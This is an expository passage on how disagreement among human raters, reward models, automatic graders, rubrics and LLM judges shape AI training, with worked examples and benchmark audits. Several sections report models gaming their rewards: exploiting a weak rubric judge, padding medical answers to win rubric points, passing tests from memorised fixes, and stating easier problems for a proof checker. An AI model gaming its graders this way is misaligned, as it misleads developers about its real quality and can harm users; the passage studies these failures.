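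These averages also hide a trade-off, because soft labels usually brought the models closer to the raters on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. This would happen if a model became less confident about everything, without learning which comments people disagree about. To test for this, Bazaid and Zubiaga paired a random disputed comment with a random unanimous one and checked whether the model's predictions were more uncertain for the disputed one. The best model succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for a simple method based on word counts and 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger commercial model, did about as well as the word-count method.

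These results give little support to the hope that soft labels will teach a model to recognise disputed questions. The task was to detect sexism, and the model saw only the text of each comment. Disputes over evidence might be easier to recognise, since a claim's text may mention trials or tradition, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Choosing what counts as a good prediction

All the methods that keep disagreement are open to the objection that a developer who avoids picking a winner in training still has to pick one in testing, when choosing the target to compare the model's predictions with. A score based on the spread of labels assumes that the raters are the right people to match. If the developer had hired four raters who accept only trials and six who accept long practice, the perfect prediction for the remedy would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. An average error rate weights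 every rater equally, so it gives the larger camp more weight. NUTMEG returns a label for each group but leaves open which one the model should use.

The choice of labels affects how well a model scores. In a 2023 competition on detecting sexism that Bazaid and Zubiaga describe, the team that ranked first against majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th against the full spread of labels. In their own study, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with two of the three Moroccan raters on 83 to 85 per cent of comments and with the third on 73 per cent, though all three had passed the checks for care. The model is therefore wrong about roughly one comment in six or more than one in four, depending on whose labels the developer treats as correct.

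Xu and Jurgens similarly criticize fairness research in this field, because most studies report how well a model predicts each group's labels without defining what result would count as fair. Chew and colleagues accept that their framework does not settle whether to prefer consensus or pluralism, and claim only that it makes the tension between them visible.

A developer who keeps every rater's label, rather than only the majority label, keeps the disagreement visible and can later change how she combines the labels without paying for new ratings. For questions of value, that may be the most any method of combining labels can offer.

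Questions of fact, though, also have an answer that doesn't depend on the raters. Suppose the model predicts the ten raters' verdicts perfectly, and a large new trial then finds that the remedy works. The model's Manhattan distance and error rate for the original labels would still be zero, because those measures compare its predictions with the raters' verdicts, not with patients' outcomes.

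## How reward models settle disputes between raters

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so when raters rank the answers differently, its scores can't agree with all of them. Developers seldom decide how training should resolve these disagreements. Instead, the formula that turns comparisons into scores determines the result, and statisticians developed that formula for a different problem.

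### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

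Suppose each of the ten raters compares the three remedy answers in pairs. Six prefer A to C, six prefer A to B, and all ten prefer C to B. Only gaps matter, so let B's score be 0. The best-fitting scores are then 1.24 for A and 1.55 for C, which lead to these predictions:

| Comparison | Share of raters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to C | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to B | 60% | 78% |
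| C preferred to B | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks C first, although most raters prefer A. It also predicts nearly as strong a preference for A over B, where raters split six to four, as for C over B, where they were unanimous. Some error is unavoidable. To predict that 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer A to C, the model would have to score both B and C 0.41 below A. It would then predict a tie between B and C, although all ten raters prefer C.

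### Training as an election

C gets the highest score because training stops when each answer's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. A higher score raises an answer's expected wins against every rival, so the answer with the most actual wins must end up with the highest score. C has 14 wins (four over A and ten over B), A has 12 and B has 4.

Ranking by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France. Voters usually apply it by giving points for rank. Giving 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place produces the same totals of 14, 12 and 4. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry score to pooled comparisons from different people ranks answers as the Borda count does. The proof assumes unlimited data,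 a separate adjustable score for each answer, and raters who compare all pairs equally often.

The result depends on things that have no bearing on whether A is better than C. If the developer had left out B, which nobody ranks first, A would have beaten C by 6 to 4. A would also have come first if raters had compared A with C more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

Paraphrases can change the winner too. Suppose the developer's sample contains four wordings of answer A, and raters split evenly over which wording is best. Each wording then gets 27 wins and C gets 26. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, think this problem is especially likely with language models, because developers generate the candidate answers by sampling, which often repeats one answer in different words. One solution they describe gives less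 weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone still has to define how close two answers must be to count.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the six who favour A claimed to prefer B to C, the totals would be 12 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C, and A would win. A rater would need to know a good deal about the other ratings to do this on purpose, but the incentive still puts careful, honest raters at a disadvantage.

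Many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two contests, C wins one and B wins none, so the preliminary vote changes the winner from C to A.

### Four rules for the same ten raters

Developers could also use rules that don't count wins at all. A max-min rule chooses the answer that is best for whichever group does worst under it, and a random-rater rule follows one rater drawn by lot. With 2, 1 and 0 points for rank, the ten raters produce these results:

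| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total wins (Borda) | C | 14 wins, against 12 for A and 4 for B |
| Majority comparison | A | Beats each rival 6 to 4 |
| Max-min | C | The worse-off group gets 1 point per rater from C and 0 from A or B |
| Random rater | A 60%, C 40% | Six raters put A first, four put C first |

Using total wins makes most sense if each answer has one true quality, which raters perceive with random error. The Bradley–Terry scores then estimate that quality, and disagreement is just noise. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, object that this assumption leaves out legitimate differences of opinion. The ten raters don't fit the assumption either, since they would give the same rankings every time.

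There is also a moral case for judging answers by their total wins, because this favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. Critics reply that it rewards bland answers.

Majority comparison treats raters as equals and picks the answer most of them prefer on each question. Condorcet's theorem also gives a reason to think the majority is right, though a weak one when raters share a standard of evidence. Max-min applies the idea, familiar from Rawls, that a policy should be acceptable to those who do worst under it. That idea supports choosing a holiday everyone can tolerate, but it gives no reason to think that the answer the unhappiest group dislikes least is more likely to be true.

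The random-rater rule gives each camp influence in proportion to its size, and nobody gains by misreporting a first choice. For a question of taste, such as how to begin a cocktail recipe, varied answers may even be welcome. But for the remedy, the model would give some patients the answer that there is no good evidence and others the answer that long use supports it, and these can't both be right.

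Raters' approval doesn't make C's claim that long use supports the remedy correct. Every rater ranks C first or second, so it looks like a fair compromise, but it is misleading if patients recover just as often without the remedy. Compromise can even guarantee an error. If one of Christensen's two diners has worked out the bill correctly, the average of their differing answers is wrong.

None of the four rules selects B, though B would have been the correct answer all along if a large trial later found that the remedy works.

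### When nobody recorded the groups

Max-min requires the developer to know which raters belong together, and pooled comparisons usually don't contain that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rating but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity. In the remedy example, the hidden context is the kind of evidence a rater accepts.

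Their main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support students on low incomes. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers an answer's usefulness by one point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20 per cent. The average user gains 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points, but 80 per cent of users prefer the answer without the grant, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

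In the remedy example too, the answer with the highest average usefulness can differ from the one with the most total wins. If each rater's favourite answer is worth 1 and their least favourite 0, A has a total of 6. C gets 4 from the raters who put it first and v from each of the six who put it second, so its total is higher than A's only if v is above one third. If those six think C is barely better than B, their least favourite, average usefulness favours A, but the Borda count still favours C because it depends only on the order of the answers.

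Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons, however many it has. But they don't think strong feelings should always count for more, since catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Collecting more comparisons from each rater helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers can look exactly like one split between strong opposing preferences. Someone who wants to avoid polarizing answers needs to tell these populations apart but can't do so from that data. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of rater.

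If the dataset links each choice to an anonymous rater, the developer can group people by how they choose and train a reward model for each group. MaxMin-RLHF trains for the worst-served group instead of the average. Xu and colleagues want dataset makers to publish individual ratings. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first included only averages and later added the individual ratings. Even with individual ratings, the choice of groups matters a great deal, because max-min gives a group of four the same protection as a group of four thousand.

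Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no group labels. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the developer can judge the answer by the low end of that range. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which. On "jailbreaks", requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the best version of the new method. That version picked the more helpful answer to harmless requests 66 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

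The improvement seems to have come from scoring answers cautiously, at the low end of the predicted range. When the researchers used the middle of the range instead, the same model favoured the harmful answer 32 per cent of the time, which was worse than the ordinary model. Cautious scoring also has a drawback on questions of fact, because it marks down any answer that some raters reject, including a true one.

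### How reward models score contested answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such disputes are, using the individual ratings behind two datasets whose makers had at first released only merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five raters who scored every answer from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of MultiPref comparisons and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 comparisons, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded comparisons with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it did not see many of these disputes.

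The researchers then read samples of the disputed comparisons and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Most disagreements were therefore about what people wanted from an answer. The category "errors" covers mistakes in the AI's answers that some raters overlooked or took less seriously than others did. None of the study's ten categories is for raters who accept different kinds of evidence, so a dispute like the one over the remedy would probably have been counted under "errors". The low figures suggest that raters of ordinary chatbot answers disagree about correctness less than about style, but they don't show how many disagreements about correctness come from carelessness.

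Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model made by Meta. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model trained on merged labels gave the answer it scored higher an average 79 per cent chance of winning when raters agreed and 80 per cent when they disagreed. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the figure was 82 per cent. Training on every individual rating lowered the first two figures to 67 and 66 per cent, so the model was less confident overall but still didn't distinguish comparisons that divide raters from those that don't.

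A small gap between two scores was a poor sign of a dispute in the single-score models the researchers trained. When they in effect paired a disputed comparison with an agreed one, the disputed one had the smaller gap only 44 to 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Models that predicted a range of scores picked out the disputed comparison 55 to 65 per cent of the time, and the best of them were just as good as the single-score models at predicting which answer raters would prefer.

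The arithmetic of the remedy example can't explain this failure, because each request in these datasets had only two answers. Perhaps the features that most raters like are often the ones they disagree about. Longer answers, for instance, tend to get higher ratings overall, and length was also the most common cause of disagreement.

Using a language model to compare the answers directly has the same problem. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed (74 per cent of comparisons) as when they agreed (73 per cent). Zhang and colleagues suggest removing disputed items from general tests of ability, because otherwise a model that asks what an unclear request means will lose to one that guesses.

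### When training overrules agreement

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet. Ge and colleagues applied two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers X to Y, X must get the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the scores must produce that ranking.

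The remedy scores already violate majority consistency, because majorities rank the answers A, C, B and the reward model ranks them C, A, B. Whether this is a defect depends on whether majorities should win.

Pareto optimality is harder to give up. The remedy scores satisfy it because they put C above B, and the Borda count always satisfies it. If everyone prefers X to Y, anyone who prefers Y to a third answer also prefers X to it, so X wins more comparisons in total. But this reasoning assumes that each answer's score can be adjusted independently, whereas a reward model calculates scores from features of the text because it also has to score answers that nobody has rated.

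Ge and colleagues studied the simplest such calculation, a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They proved that the usual methods of fitting the weights, including Bradley–Terry, can violate both axioms. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a linear score could produce the majority ranking in their counterexample, but these fitting methods don't find it.

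Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use a simpler example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* to explain why this happens. With numbers filled in, one rater judges answers by giving a weight of 0.5 to how well sourced they are and 1 to how clear they are.

| Answer | Sourcing | Clarity | Rater's value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
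| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

If the developer limits the size of the weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on sourcing (1.00, against 0.06 for clarity), because two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in sourcing. Y then scores higher than Z, even though the only rater prefers Z. When several raters disagree, the developer doesn't need to impose a limit. A large gap between scores would fit the votes on the losing side very badly, so the fitting keeps the weights small.

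Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible formulas, such as polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. The proofs give little indication of how often it would fail in the much larger networks that companies train. The axiom also applies only when all raters agree, which is rare when there are many of them. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then give the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

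Researchers have proposed several repairs. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. It takes answers in order of how many majority contests they won, skipping any that would violate a unanimous preference or that a linear score could not put in that place. The rule satisfies both the unanimity and majority axioms, provided a linear score could reproduce each rater's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. If the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly across all directions, linear scores respect unanimity under some further assumptions, but they can still go against majorities.

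Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, start from the fact that a linear score cannot produce every ranking. If three answers lie on a line, the score can only rise or fall along it, so the middle answer never comes first. If a model's only feature were how favourable an answer is to the remedy, C, the compromise, would lie between A and B, and no weight could make it win. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore allow each answer a small bonus or penalty and calculate the least total adjustment that satisfies the axioms. The adjustments apply only to answers that raters have already seen, so a developer has to score new answers with the linear part alone. A version of their method that also penalizes the linear part for its mistakes violated the axioms 16 per cent less often than linear Bradley–Terry on a real dataset.

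Satisfying the axioms does not guarantee a correct answer to a question of fact. A reward model that matched the first raters' unanimous verdicts on the cystic fibrosis answers would have learned to repeat the errors they missed.

### From scores to answers

Even a reward model that ranked answers fairly might not produce a fair chatbot. Post-training uses the scores to change how often the main model gives each answer, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the result is

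new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Using the Bradley–Terry scores for the remedy, the results vary widely:

| Starting probabilities | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1 | 38% | 11% | 51% |
| One third each | 10 | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| A 80%, B 15%, C 5% | 1 | 88% | 5% | 7% |

All three rows use the same scores, and C scores highest. When training strongly favors high scores, C's modest lead is enough for the model to produce it almost every time, and A, the first choice of six raters out of ten, almost disappears. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse". When training favors high scores only weakly, the starting model's tendencies can outweigh the raters' preferences, as in the last row, where C remains rare. None of the rows matches the raters' first choices, which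 split 60 to 40 between A and C.

Some researchers avoid scores because a score puts answers in a single order, while majorities sometimes prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains the model to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. When majority preferences form a circle like this, the model varies its answers. When one answer beats every other, as A does here, the model gives only that answer, provided training doesn't also keep it close to the starting model. The four raters who accept long practice would then never get the answer they prefer, even though the method can randomize.

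Nash learning has an advantage when comparisons leave out how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues compare methods by their worst case, the largest factor by which the average rater's satisfaction can fall short of the best achievable. They report a theorem that no method has a better worst case than Nash learning if each rater supplies one anonymous comparison and raters respond sharply to differences in quality. The worst case for standard reward training is at least about twice as bad. The theorem is about satisfaction, so developers can't use it to determine which method would make the model more accurate.

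A developer who wants the model's answers to reflect the raters' shares has to train for that explicitly. Halpern and three colleagues have proposed training a small set of reward models whose combined choices match how often raters chose each answer. For the remedy, one reward model could rank the answers as the six raters do and another as the four do, and the chatbot could follow the first 60 per cent of the time. Over thousands of conversations, its answers would match the raters' split. But a patient who asks once would get one group's answer and no sign that other raters disagreed.

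## Tests, rubrics and automatic graders

A reward model learns its scores from raters' comparisons, but an automatic grader doesn't need them because somebody has already specified what a correct answer must look like. Developers rely on graders particularly for mathematics and programming, where an ordinary program can mark the answers. They call training with these graders reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "Verifiable" only means that a program can return a mark, so people can still disagree about whether the mark is right.

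### How a mark becomes a reward

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, often eight.
2. The grader marks each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

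Suppose the model writes eight programs to fix a bug, and two pass the tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each result and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass a score of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If three of the six failures were correct programs that the tests wrongly rejected, training discourages them just as strongly as the three that didn't work. With a divided panel of raters, the data would show some dissenting votes, but an automatic grader records only one mark for each answer.

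If all eight programs get the same mark, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Each type of grader gets its standard from someone:

| Grader | Who sets the standard | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Whoever wrote the answer | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |
| Software tests | The programmer who wrote the tests | 1 if the code passes them all, otherwise 0 |
| Rubric | The experts who chose the criteria and their points, and the model that applies them | Usually a share of the points |

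If the reference answer for the remedy is "not verified", the model gets no credit for agreeing with the four raters who accept long practice as evidence, however good its reasons are.

### When the tests reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. Its fix must pass tests it hasn't seen, which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing the faulty ones.

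Many faults remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems.

Just over a third of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmers happened to add. That name wasn't in the bug report, so a working repair that lacked the function would fail. Another 19 per cent had tests that were too wide. In one, the bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.

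A model can still pass a test like this if it has memorized what the programmers did. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning referred to an optional setting that wasn't in the bug report but appeared in later release notes for the software.

OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that set too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while a separate team of engineers, five to a task, counted 249. Some tests had the opposite fault and accepted incomplete repairs. The best models were already passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks, which is more than the share that was unbroken by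 either count, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors too, although a problem with a numerical answer leaves little room for a programmer's habits. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the very hard problems in FrontierMath, and a program compares the model's answers with theirs. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

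The three audits covered different shares of their sets, so their headline figures aren't comparable:

| Set | Items | Reviewed closely | Found faulty | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | About 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 731 | 286 | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | Whole set | 147 | 42% |

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models kept failing them, so 59.4 per cent is probably far too high for the whole set. But nobody audited the other 362, so 16 per cent is only a minimum.

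A wrong answer to a FrontierMath problem is a mistake that the mathematician who made it would presumably admit once someone pointed it out, whereas a test that requires `get_annotation` enforces one programmer's choice among several that would have worked. The engineers and the AI agents did not entirely agree on which tests were too strict. Benchmarks only measure a model, but developers use the same kinds of tests and answer keys as rewards, where similar faults would probably teach the model something wrong.

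A program can also check a response precisely without measuring whether the response is any good. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions such as avoiding commas or the letter "c". A model can pass by writing nonsense that contains neither.

### Experts and their points

Most questions in medicine or law have no answer that a program can look up, so developers use rubrics. Experts choose the criteria and how many points each is worth, and a second language model, called the judge, marks which criteria an answer meets.

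The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and, by Mehta and colleagues' count, 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The 262 physicians who worked on it had practised in 60 countries. They gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. HealthBench also has a much smaller set of consensus criteria on matters such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clearly enough.

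Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI describe how their experts write rubrics. One expert drafts a prompt, a reference answer and a rubric based on that answer, a second expert reviews them, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. The author also marks an answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same marks. A criterion against alliteration in poems failed this check because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the author had to define the term. Rubrics written this way seem to work well for training. Training a small model on 1,000 such prompts raised the share of criteria it met on unseen prompts by 15.5 percentage points, and the model also improved on two outside benchmarks.

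This procedure makes the judge agree with the author, but another expert might have written a different rubric. Suppose a specialist in clinical trials writes one for the remedy:

- Says that trials have not confirmed the remedy: 5 points
- Mentions the long record of use: 2 points
- Says that the remedy works or that long use supports it: −4 points

A common scoring formula gives an answer the points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids, then divides by the total available, here 11. Answer C ("long use supports it, but trials have not confirmed it") meets all three criteria, including the negative one, and scores 7/11. Answer A ("there is no good evidence that it works") is harder to mark, because it doesn't mention trials but implies that they haven't confirmed the remedy. A lenient judge would give it the 5 points, and a strict one would not. A traditional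 practitioner might keep the three criteria but give the last one 4 points instead of −4.

| Answer | Trial specialist's points, lenient judge | Trial specialist's points, strict judge | Practitioner's points, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The practitioner's rubric ranks C first by a wide margin. The trial specialist's rubric ranks A first only with the lenient judge, so whether the model learns to say A or C depends on how the judge reads one sentence, which the specialist may never have thought about.

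Adding up points also assumes that one criterion can make up for another. A physician who gives 10 points for telling someone to call an ambulance presumably doesn't think several reminders to drink water are an adequate substitute. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics using a weighted sum, which treats criteria as interchangeable in this way. The model's score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required it not to bury the referral in text.

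The study also measured how edits to answers changed the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length alone doesn't explain the harm, since cutting the answers by 42 per cent didn't change the consensus score. Keeping the criteria word for word, but grouping them so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. A version with rewritten groups reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. A language model, not physicians, assigned the scores, although two judges that weren't given a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

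*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the experts' points with a statistical method from educational testing. The method learns how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from poor ones, then estimates the quality that best explains which criteria an answer met. Models trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than models trained on the usual sum of points. But the method assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, much as Bradley–Terry assumes that each answer has one true score. A rubric that combined the views of the trial specialist and the practitioner would break this assumption, because answers that met one expert's criteria would tend to fail the other's.

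### The judge that applies the rubric

A model can learn during training to exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models from different companies check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. In medicine, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger one. In about a third of the mistakes, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out, as the lenient judge does when it gives A its 5 points.

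Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the three leading models with human graders in medicine and science. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on "met" and "not met" so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Perfect agreement scores 100, and the models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Mahmoud and colleagues place this within the range of agreement between human experts reported by HealthBench and PRBench, a newer benchmark of professional questions in law and finance.

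If the two verdicts were equally common and errors were split evenly between them, a score of 80 would mean disagreement on one criterion in five. So two physicians judging the same answer against the same criterion probably still disagree fairly often, even though a third has already set the criterion. A judge that matched one of them perfectly would contradict the other just as often, and we can't tell from these figures which physician was right.

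In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge affects the finished model. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with each of five judges, keeping the rubrics and the judges' instructions the same. On the English part of HealthBench, the five trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, and the untrained model scored 0.257. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring trained models was about as large as the lowest-scoring one's improvement over the untrained model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, the trained models scored between 0.345 and 0.406.

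It is hard to say which judge is best, because two studies had different results. In Liu and colleagues' study, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge produced the highest HealthBench score of the five judges, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B did better on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini also marked the final answers in Liu and colleagues' study, which could have helped the model it had trained, but they report a similar ranking when another company's model did the marking. The two studies also started from different models and asked the judges for marks in different ways.

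The limit on answer length also affects scores. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, with answers cut off at about 4,000 characters, the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. Nearly all the trained model's answers had reached the limit.

### Skipping the disputed answers

Liu and colleagues propose using two judges and ignoring the answers on which they strongly disagree. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the program uses the probability the judge gave each rating to calculate an average rating and a confidence of 1/(1 + variance). It then weights each judge's average by its confidence. Suppose one judge gives all its probability to 4 and the other splits it evenly between 2 and 4. The first has an average of 4 and a confidence of 1. The second has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 +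 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or about 3.7, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

For medicine, the program skips an answer if the two ratings differ by more than 1.2. It replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the answers it kept, so training neither encourages nor discourages the skipped answer.

The combination scored 0.364 on HealthBench, against 0.339 for the best single judge. Averaging two judges without skipping anything did no better than using the better one alone. On GPQA Diamond the combination scored 0.412 against 0.406, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant.

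The medical result also needs caution. In the test that Liu and colleagues used to set the threshold, the score was 0.314 when no answers were skipped, 0.273 when 2 per cent were, 0.330 at 5 per cent and 0.301 at 9 per cent. It is hard to see why the score would fall, rise and fall again as more answers are skipped. Scores may vary between training runs by about as much as the reported improvement. The threshold also came from a sample of HealthBench conversations, so the test was not entirely independent.

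Even if the method does raise scores, it matters which answers it skips. Suppose one judge accepts only controlled trials as evidence and the other also accepts long practice, and they rate the three remedy answers like this:

| Answer | First judge | Second judge | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | No |
| B | 1 | 3 | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Only C remains, so when the program gives A and B the average reward of the kept answers, all three have the same reward and the model learns nothing. If it said A 80 per cent of the time before training, this question does nothing to change that. Skipping the dispute leaves the answer to the habits the model picked up earlier and to whatever it infers from questions on which the judges agreed. Nobody chose the resulting standard for the remedy, and it may well belong to one of the two camps, so skipping the dispute isn't necessarily neutral.

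The benchmark is unlikely to reveal the problem if such questions are rare. The best threshold skipped only about 5 per cent of answers in medicine, but about 24 per cent in science. Liu and colleagues warn that the skipped answers could include cases where one judge noticed a danger that the other missed. Errors that both judges make stay in the training data, because the program checks only whether the judges agree.

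Some disagreements between judges are noise, and skipping those is sensible. A developer could roughly identify these by asking each judge again with the criteria in a different order. A disagreement that persists is worth showing to a person, who can correct the rubric, or decide that the question needs an answer like C and reward that answer directly.

### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians can have a proof checked without judges by writing it in Lean, the language Mochizuki's group is using for its work on the abc conjecture. Unless the checker is faulty, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but it doesn't show that the statement means what its author intended.

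The two can differ in small details. In ordinary arithmetic, 5 is the only whole number n for which n − 5 = 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so by convention subtraction stops at zero, and 3 − 5 is also 0. Someone who carelessly copied the sentence into Lean could then give a valid proof that it is false, but the proof would be about a different kind of subtraction.

The same goes for the word "verified". Lean would accept a proof that the remedy claim is verified under one camp's definition and a proof that it isn't verified under the other's. If a developer used Lean as a grader and let the model write its own formal statements, the model could also earn the reward by stating an easier problem than the one it was given.

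For this reason, somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim after Lean has accepted a proof. If a written paper comes with Lean code, somebody also has to compare the paper's argument with the code. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says the reason for the mismatch may be that its models found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only the proof in the code, and people who want to rely on the one in the paper still have to read it.

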